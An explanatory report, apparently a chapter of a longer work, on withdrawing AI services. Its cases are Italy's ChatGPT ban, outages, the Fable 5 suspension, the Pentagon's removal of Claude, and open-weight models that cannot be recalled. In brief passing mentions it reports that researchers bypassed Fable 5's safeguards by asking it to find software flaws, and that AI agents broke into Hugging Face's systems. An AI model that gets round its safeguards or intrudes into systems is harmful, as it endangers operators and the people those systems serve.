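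Some tasks need no fallback because nobody will want them done by hand again. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives the example of calculating with logarithm tables. Yao treats whether a task is obsolete and whether people still need what they learned by doing it as separate questions. A junior caseworker in the benefits office may spend months copying figures from payslips, which software can do well. But after several hundred ordinary payslips, the caseworker can recognise a strange one. If the office no longer hires anyone to copy the figures, it will have to find another way to teach caseworkers to recognise strange payslips.

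## ChatGPT outages, Italy's ban and the Fable 5 suspension

A shortage of trained staff takes years to develop, but an AI service can stop within minutes. Researchers can treat such an interruption as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare people who lost the service with people who kept it. These interruptions provide some of the only direct measurements of the effects of suddenly losing a modern AI system. Most lasted hours or weeks, and users could nearly always switch to another AI system.

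### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its developer, OpenAI, cut off users in Italy without notice. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the concerns. During the ban, Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as they type, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available. People could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

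Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. The effect of the ban is the difference between two changes:

(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

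The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

The ban had no significant effect on overall output. It also had no significant effect on the output of experienced programmers, except that they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they could not easily correct, though it may simply have distracted them.

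The finding of "no significant effect" for experienced programmers doesn't rule out a fairly large loss. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 13% fall in their chance of producing anything on a given day to a 6% rise.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban by tracking the contributions of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. The quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently produced 15.2% less, while the others showed no significant change. Programmers in Italy also took up fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for that is weaker.

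### Why the studies of the ban disagree

Bonabi and colleagues criticise Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study for covering only the first few days. But in their own weekly figures, the largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no loss. The short period covered by the earlier study therefore cannot be the main reason the two studies disagree.

The teams' different measures could explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day. A programmer who made six changes instead of ten would show no loss on that measure but a 40% loss in a count. However, they found a similar pattern when they counted contributions. The teams also defined inexperience differently. One included anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half the sample, and the other included only the newest quarter.

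Neither result is very robust. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. That version covered about 8,000 professional users and measured output by the hour. The estimate disappeared when they enlarged the sample and changed the measure. In Bonabi and colleagues' data, Italian output was already falling slightly relative to France and Portugal in the weeks before the ban. That earlier decline was not statistically significant, but the average fall after the ban would be nearer 5% than 6.4% if measured against only the last week before it.

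Both teams' averages also include programmers whom the ban may not have affected. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, notes that some may never have used ChatGPT and that others may have evaded the ban. If only a quarter of the programmers had relied on ChatGPT, and nobody else changed their habits, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among those who relied on it. Nobody knows the true share, so the studies measure the ban's effect on Italian programmers as a group much better than they measure ChatGPT's value to its users.

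Bonabi and colleagues argue that programmers had no alternative to ChatGPT because Google's and Anthropic's chatbots had not yet launched in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky list both as available. The European launch dates support Bonabi and colleagues on those two products, but Bing was available, and Copilot may also have helped. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

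Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed ones. Lost output during the ban could hardly justify such a gap, since losing a whole month's profit should reduce the value of a company priced at fifteen times its yearly profit by less than 1%. Shareholders may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules afterwards, or something else may have hurt the exposed companies that month.

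*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by the same team, reports a more direct effect on work. During the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company. Software for detecting AI-written text also indicated that the Italian analysts were using AI less, so VPNs had not fully undone the ban.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

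Technical failures are shorter than Italy's ban but happen repeatedly, so researchers can average over several of them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours each, and about sixteen hours in total. They fell on different days and at different times, so ordinary daily market patterns are unlikely to explain the results.

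Trading volume fell significantly during the outages. Singapore Management University, the researchers' university, has published two figures for the fall. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts it at roughly 6%. Chong reports that the fall did not begin until about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, so investors were probably using it to digest information before they traded, not to place orders. Volume fell most for companies that had just released news.

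Small investors show signs of the same dependence. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that their trades began to follow an AI-based measure of market sentiment after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects for companies whose shares were held by institutions that trade often.

A fall in trading is good evidence that people used the tool but poor evidence of harm, because an investor who cannot summarise a company report may make the same trade a few hours later. Markets also kept working throughout. Cheng told Lee that fears of one failed AI tool shutting down the market are "unwarranted", because large institutions use several. Using several tools helps if one supplier fails, but not if the suppliers fail together.

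*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) counts 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, a little under one a month. The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* describes several more failures in 2026, including one at the end of April, when an overloaded system stopped some users logging in, and another in which file uploads and a coding service failed for about four hours. Failures this short give users little reason to practise working without AI, because most users can wait for the service to return.

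### Four days without language models

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have to keep working without AI, which trading records cannot show. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up all language models for four consecutive working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, an English teacher, a DJ and a content creator.

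Participants coped partly by doing less. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor and put off other tasks until the study ended. Others found ordinary web searches had become laborious, and several had underestimated how long their work would take. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked late. Some asked colleagues for help, which they found awkward, though two thought the answers were better than AI's. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

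These accounts help explain why a short interruption can seem to do little harm. If a participant postpones a task and the diary ends before the deadline, the task does not count as lost. The study had no control group and did not measure output, so it cannot show how much work was lost. The participants also knew exactly when they would get AI back.

The participants had also all agreed to give up ChatGPT, which excludes the people who would have found that hardest. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2025 it began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, who had to do some tasks without it. So many programmers declined to take part because of this requirement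 that METR no longer considered the results reliable. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, 30% to 50% of those who did take part admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

### What people would accept to give up AI

A refusal to take part shows only that the payment offered was too low. Economists can estimate the loss by asking how much money people would need to give something up, an amount called willingness to accept. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates this for generative AI. American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for one month. Multiplying this by about 82 million users and twelve months gives the yearly total in the title.

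The multiplication assumes that the twelfth month without AI is as bad as the first, and that the loss if everyone went without AI is the sum of individual losses. The second assumption could overstate the total, because participants in the Korean study saw going without AI as a competitive disadvantage, which would largely vanish if their rivals lost AI too. It could also understate the total, because someone who gives up a chatbot for a month can still rely on a bank and a hospital that use AI. The survey answers also leave out harm to third parties, such as a claimant whose caseworker can no longer decide claims.

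### The Fable 5 suspension

The largest sudden withdrawal of a leading AI model so far came three days after the model's launch. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

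The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial product. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations resume using Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms the next day, with access through other companies' cloud services to follow.

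The suspension lasted nearly nineteen days, but it is a weak test of whether AI deployments can be withdrawn. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, which was too short to dismiss anyone, lose a skill or redesign a procedure around it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which many customers had been using the week before. Rival companies' models were also available. Most users could therefore cope by selecting another model from a menu, which is even easier than switching vendors. The military's phase-out of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is a harder test because the military had been using the models for longer.

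*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) looked for an effect by comparing 297 programmers who had credited Fable 5 in at least one proposed code change during those three days with 8,908 who had credited Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. A separate analysis followed programmers through five earlier model upgrades. If the conclusion in the paper's title holds for Fable 5, programmers lost little when they returned to the older model. But both groups had AI throughout, so the comparison cannot show what they would have lost without it. People who adopt a model within three days of its launch may also be unusually quick to adapt when it is withdrawn.

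| Interruption and study | Length studied | AI still available | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky | First four working days | Copilot, Bing, ChatGPT by VPN | Austria, France and Spain | No significant overall change in output |
| Italy's ban, Bonabi and colleagues | Four weeks | The same | France and Portugal | Output down 6.4% |
| Italy's ban, Bertomeu and colleagues | Four weeks | The same | Less exposed Italian companies | Share prices about 9% lower |
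| Eight outages, Cheng and colleagues | 18 minutes to four hours each | A few rivals | Average trading | Volume down roughly 6% or 10% |
| Diary study, Oh and colleagues | Four days | None, by agreement | No control group | Tasks delayed, dropped or done to a lower standard |
| Fable 5 suspension | Nearly 19 days | Older Anthropic models and all rivals | Users of Opus 4.8 | Compares two AI models, not AI with no AI |

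### From hours to months

The loss from a month-long outage can't be estimated by multiplying up the loss from a two-hour one. Suppose the housing benefit office receives 1,000 claims a day, its caseworkers can decide 400 by hand, and the AI system can decide 1,500 when it is running. If the system fails for one day, it leaves a backlog of 600 claims, which it clears in a little more than a day after it returns. If it fails for thirty days, the backlog reaches 18,000 and takes another 36 days to clear.

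Write *a* for the claims that arrive each day, *m* for the number the staff can decide by hand, *r* for the number the system can decide, and *L* for the length of the failure in days. The total delay, adding up the days that all the claims spend waiting, is

½(*a* − *m*)*L*² × (1 + (*a* − *m*) / (*r* − *a*)).

The one-day failure causes 660 claim-days of delay and the thirty-day failure causes 594,000, or 900 times as much, because total delay grows with the square of the failure's length. The harm grows even faster if a claimant can wait two days for a decision but faces eviction after three weeks.

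Adaptation, however, reduces the total delay. If the office borrows enough caseworkers from neighbouring towns to decide 1,000 claims a day by hand from the eleventh day, the backlog stops growing at 6,000 and the total delay falls to 186,000 claim-days. That is less than a third of the earlier figure but still about 280 times the delay from a one-day failure.

Extrapolating from a short outage can therefore overstate or understate the harm of a long one. The first hours include disruption from surprise, which fades as people find another tool or relearn an old method, so multiplying them up will exaggerate the harm to an organisation that can restore its fallback quickly. It will understate the harm where people have merely postponed their work or where a reserve is running down. In the GPS estimates, for example, losses rose as backup clocks drifted. Errors can also surface late, as when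 the Finnish accountants had been without their program for months before the tax office noticed that their figures did not match. An organisation with little fallback left should assume that a long outage would be worse than a short one suggests.

Because the evidence is old, it may also underestimate the effect of losing current tools. The Italian programmers lost a chatbot that most people had known about for four months. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that newer tools, including agents that work on their own, had raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. If programmers who lost these tools returned to their earlier output, they would make about 64% fewer changes and ship about 23% fewer releases. They would do worse if their skills had decayed, or if they had taken on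 more software than they could maintain by hand.

None of these events took every AI system away from a whole sector at once. Failures at shared suppliers come closest, since one fault can interrupt many services. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. The outage ended within hours, so people could still cope by waiting.

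## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

People can wait out a short failure, but an organisation that permanently loses an AI system has to replace it or do the work another way. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to remove Claude within six months. It had used Claude since 2024 and fought a war while replacing it.

### The dispute and the deadline

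In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a particular use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the department's systems if the two sides could not agree.

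On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threat to compel supply suggests that the department considered Claude hard to replace, although Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

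Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that a week into the war the military was still using Claude, and that AI was helping it identify potential targets quickly.

Reports give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it online on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department notified Anthropic on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the department confirmed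 this publicly on 5 March.

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

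The six-month period ended on 27 August with Claude still in use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 90% as a share of the classified AI workload. This share could be measured in users, programs or queries, and the last tenth may have been the hardest to move.

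On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The statement came 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original deadline.

### Why removal took seven months

The department had no approved substitute for Claude on its classified networks, because in February no other major chatbot had permission to work there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (2026). Anthropic's own clearance for classified projects had taken 18 months of vetting. Any replacement model needed security approval, as did the military systems that would run on it. Defence technology companies could replace Claude sooner in their own commercial systems, and some began within days, according to Capital Brief.

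Staff had also built tools around Claude, including workflows (series of automated tasks) and agents that searched through large amounts of data. Developers usually adjust the instructions for such tools by trial and error until one model responds well. Another model may respond differently, so they have to rewrite and retest the instructions. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had created if they changed models, according to a Reuters report in Military Times.

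Claude's use in the Maven Smart System made it harder to remove. Maven, which the software company Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to find satellite images and drone footage, then pass the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Developers had written some of Maven's instructions and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as connect a new model. The department depended on how quickly Palantir could do this.

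The department had to find out where else it relied on Claude. After the order, it told contractors to assess and report their use of Anthropic's products. A good exit plan would already have included this information.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Several staff and contractors thought Claude was better than its rivals and expected the dispute to end in a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting on a deal before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another supplier or stay able to switch back to Anthropic quickly.

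Waiting can be sensible for each manager even if it delays the whole organisation. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of a settlement is *p*, moving to another model would cost *C*, and being late would cost *D*. If a settlement would make the move unnecessary, the manager does better on average to wait when

*pC* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

With a one-in-three chance of a settlement, waiting pays unless being late would cost more than half as much as the move itself.

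A settlement seemed plausible. Soon after designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department told the company that they were "very close" to a contract. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, at an early stage of its lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the administration was still divided over the company in September.

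### Predictions and outcome

A senior Pentagon official predicted that Claude would be an "enormous pain" to disentangle, according to Fortune (2026). Trump later implied in his order that removal would be easy, writing that the government did not need Claude. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

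The official was right about the difficulty, but the department finished well before Saunders's range suggested. Saunders was probably describing the usual procedure. The department controls much of its own approval process and can speed it up when its leaders insist, and Vincent calls this migration "fast-tracked". The faster approval may also have involved less testing, but the department has not published enough about its checks to show whether it did.

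The outcome also shows why an organisation's own deadline is a weak test of whether it can withdraw an AI system. The notice period was six months and replacing Claude took a little over seven. A strict cut-off on 27 August would have interrupted the remaining work for up to 39 days, but the department avoided this by overrunning. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, so the department had apparently allowed itself more time.

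Anthropic could not have enforced the original date, because it had no access to Claude once the department had installed it in a national security system. A customer whose supplier runs the model on its own computers might not be able to keep using it past a deadline. Customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of a government order. But a department whose staff all wanted to stop using Claude might have removed it within the six months.

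### Conflicting accounts of when use ended

Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and for Palantir had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the week before the 5 October statement, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several also said Claude was embedded in Maven.

Both accounts could be partly right. The remaining 10% of the work might have included intelligence tasks outside Maven, and the BBC did not give a separate date for Claude's use in Maven. But if Claude was still running in Maven in late September, Michael was wrong.

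Michael was better placed to know, but he had conducted the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the move as a success. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing Maven as they had last seen it; one had watched Palantir demonstrate it earlier in the year. Their claim that Claude was still in use somewhere in the department is more convincing, since several people made it independently and Michael himself had said that some work remained. It is still uncertain when Claude left Maven.

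Even the October statement may have been too sweeping. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses Anthropic forbids. His answer leaves room for other uses, such as finding weaknesses in the department's own software with Mythos, a model the Pentagon has remained interested in. But Michael may have been speaking loosely, and he did not say any such use was taking place.

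### Court rulings since the deadline

No court had reversed the removal by 20 November. Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the day the original six months ended, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under a military procurement law and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

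According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the supply chain act does not require one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from defence contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

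A victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back. Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

### Vendor switch and full withdrawal

The Pentagon mostly switched vendors, with models from OpenAI and xAI taking over work that Claude had done. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, though it may have improved by the time Michael spoke.

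A few tasks went back to people and ordinary software. In March an official told Reuters that some staff had started searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is the only full withdrawal that press reports of the phase-out describe. Nobody has published how many tasks it involved or how much longer they took. Staff may have given the same tasks to another AI model a few months later.

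The table sets out what the switch required and what working without AI would require.

| Part of the fallback | Vendor switch | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who can learn to use another model | Enough analysts to search images and reports themselves |
| Equipment | A rival model that runs on classified networks | Search tools and spreadsheets that can cope with the volume of data |
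| Records | Instructions and workflows rewritten for the new model | Procedures for doing each task by hand |
| Suppliers | OpenAI, xAI or Google, and Palantir to rebuild Maven | Contractors who can provide trained analysts |
| Legal authority | New contracts and security approvals | Rules that let staff work without AI and take longer |

The department worked through much of the middle column in seven months. We can infer little from this success about the right-hand column, because rival models were available throughout, so the department did not have to find out whether its analysts could work without AI.

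There are some reasons to think they could. The department had used Claude for only about two years when Trump gave the order, and had used the version built for national security work for less than one. The Maven project began in 2017, long before Claude existed, so many people who analysed intelligence without a language model probably still work for the department or its contractors.

The volume of work could be a bigger obstacle than lost skill, as it was for Sri Lanka's farmers. Analysts working by hand might judge each image as well as before but get through far fewer than they do with AI, which would be a problem if commanders have come to plan around the speed at which AI finds possible targets. The department might accept slower analysis for months in peacetime, but a unit under attack could not.

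Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department should have several. Having several will make the next vendor switch easier, since a second model will already be approved and familiar to users. It does not preserve the ability to work without AI, which the department's wider push to adopt AI may erode. One official told Vincent that staff must put each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants people to learn a new skill, but a team that follows the rule will never complete a piece of work without AI.

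## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If the developer later decides the model is dangerous, it cannot get the copies back, and it often does not know who has them. Anthropic could not switch off Claude either once the Pentagon had installed it on its own networks, but Anthropic did know who had it.

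An open-weight release is irreversible because nobody can make every user stop using the model, even if they might manage perfectly well without it. This differs from the earlier cases, such as Sri Lanka, where the government had no trouble stopping fertilizer imports but farmers could not manage without them.

Both problems can arise with the same model. Suppose the housing benefit office runs an open-weight model on its own server, and criminals use the same model to forge tenancy agreements. The government can order the office to turn off its copy, and the office then has to find out whether its caseworkers can still decide claims without it. The forgers will ignore the order, so it could seriously disrupt the office's work while doing little to stop the forgery.

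### Why a release is permanent

A provider runs a hosted model on computers it controls, so it can disable the model the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The provider can also monitor how people use the model, ban customers and update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The copy runs without contacting the developer, who may not know it exists.

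People can also rename their copies, compress them by storing each number less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware, or retrain them, which may remove their safeguards. The simplest way to find copies is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with the original's, but this fails if even one number in the model has been changed.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have developed better methods for tracing modified models. Some infer which model a variant descends from, and others put a watermark in the weights that can survive modification. But these methods require examining a copy, so they work better for copies on public websites than for those on private hard disks.

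Recalling an open-weight model requires deleting every copy, because anyone with a surviving copy can easily make more. If there are *n* copies, and the authorities find and delete each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that they delete them all is *q*ⁿ. With 100 copies and a 95% chance of deleting each, that is about 0.6%.

Removing a model from popular websites can still reduce its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can recall every copy of a published model, but that removing it from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users. The developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

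### Attempts to withdraw a model

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone leaked the weights as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from each other's computers. Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests to limit the spread. After Meta complained about a GitHub repository on 20 March, GitHub (2023) applied the takedown to a network of 403 repositories, but this could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for public download that July, so the leaked model soon lost much of its importance.

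The leak also exposed a weakness in staged release, in which a developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. The developer can reverse a step while the model stays on its own computers. Once it sends the weights to even a limited group of researchers, any one of them can make the release permanent by leaking the weights.

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. They said the next day that they had accidentally missed a required step, "toxicity testing", according to Android Authority. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported.

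OctoAI, which hosted open models for customers, was already offering WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI openly said it chose a general name because it expected to switch to better variants later, but anyone searching a list of hosted models for "WizardLM" would have missed the model.

In August 2024, the company Runway took down the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum said the removal seemed to be a response to their questions about models whose training data may have included images of child sexual abuse. Volunteers soon put the model on a new page. In April 2025, Hugging Face's counter showed 3.77 million downloads from that page over the previous month. The counter includes automated and repeated downloads, so the number of people was smaller. Another copy, hyliu's *sd1.5backup*,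 is a single compressed file called "runway.tar.gz", a name that does not mention Stable Diffusion.

Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech. Microsoft (2025) said on 5 September that it had disabled the model's GitHub repository after discovering that people were using the tool in ways it had not intended. A volunteer had already made a backup the day before. In December Microsoft released a smaller version with ready-made voices in a fixed format, to reduce the risk of deepfakes, but it could not add this safeguard to the old copies.

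Google made a more limited withdrawal in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented news stories about her, and on 31 October Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* reports that developers could still download the weights. Google was trying to keep the model away from casual users and did not attempt a recall.

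Hosting sites also remove models selectively. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified model that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Stricter moderation would probably send some users elsewhere. A site called Pirate Face already distributes open models as torrents, which no single company can remove. The site claims that nobody can ever take them down, but a torrent stops working when nobody is sharing the file.

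### What the law can order

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model first. Although the Act calls the order a "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable brought *Article 93* into force on 2 August 2026.

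In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back what customers already have. The developer of an open-weight model can stop its own supply by deleting the download page, but to recall the model it can do little more than ask people to delete their copies. A shutdown order like the one in the American kill-switch bill would be similarly hard to carry out, because the developer has no connection to the copies.

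Article 93 applies to providers, so a request to the original developer would not by itself bind a website where someone else had uploaded the model. The Commission would need the website's cooperation or another legal power. The Act's definition of making a model available covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Act therefore probably covers a company that gives away weights to attract cloud customers, but not a hobbyist who shares a copy.

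A company that substantially retrains a model may count as the provider of the modified version, and the Commission would then also have to deal with that company separately. There can be many modified versions to trace. Developers have built about 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026).

Copyright is also an uncertain basis for a recall. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects model weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Even if it does, many developers can no longer withdraw permission to use their models. Alibaba, for example, released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to use and share them as long as users follow its terms.

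The law can reach businesses more easily than it can reach anonymous users. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they use Chinese open-weight models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using such models, and 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models, @IT reported. By mid-October the government was relying on narrower measures such as limits on public procurement, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A ban would probably make most large companies stop using the models, but they would also have the most work to do to move to another system.

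### Open weights as a fallback

The same permanence makes open-weight models useful when a supplier withdraws a model. A customer who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or gets into a dispute with a government. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the request. It used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse and contain the attack instead, Straight Arrow News reported. The American models were still available, but an open-weight model would have been just as useful if their owners had withdrawn them.

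Open weights also protect users when a developer stops releasing the weights of new models. Jordamøn reported in April 2026 that Alibaba had kept several of its best new models closed from September 2025, but that the original Qwen-Image, an image generator, remained available. According to @IT, Alibaba has since published weights for a large new model under a licence that limits commercial use.

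Changing to an open-weight model is still a vendor switch, so it would give the benefits office's caseworkers no more practice at working without AI. The office would also need suitable computers, and the largest open models are too big for most organisations to run themselves. @IT describes Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, as impractical to run locally, so most users would have to rent it from a hosting company. That company could also cut them off, but they could move the same weights to another host.

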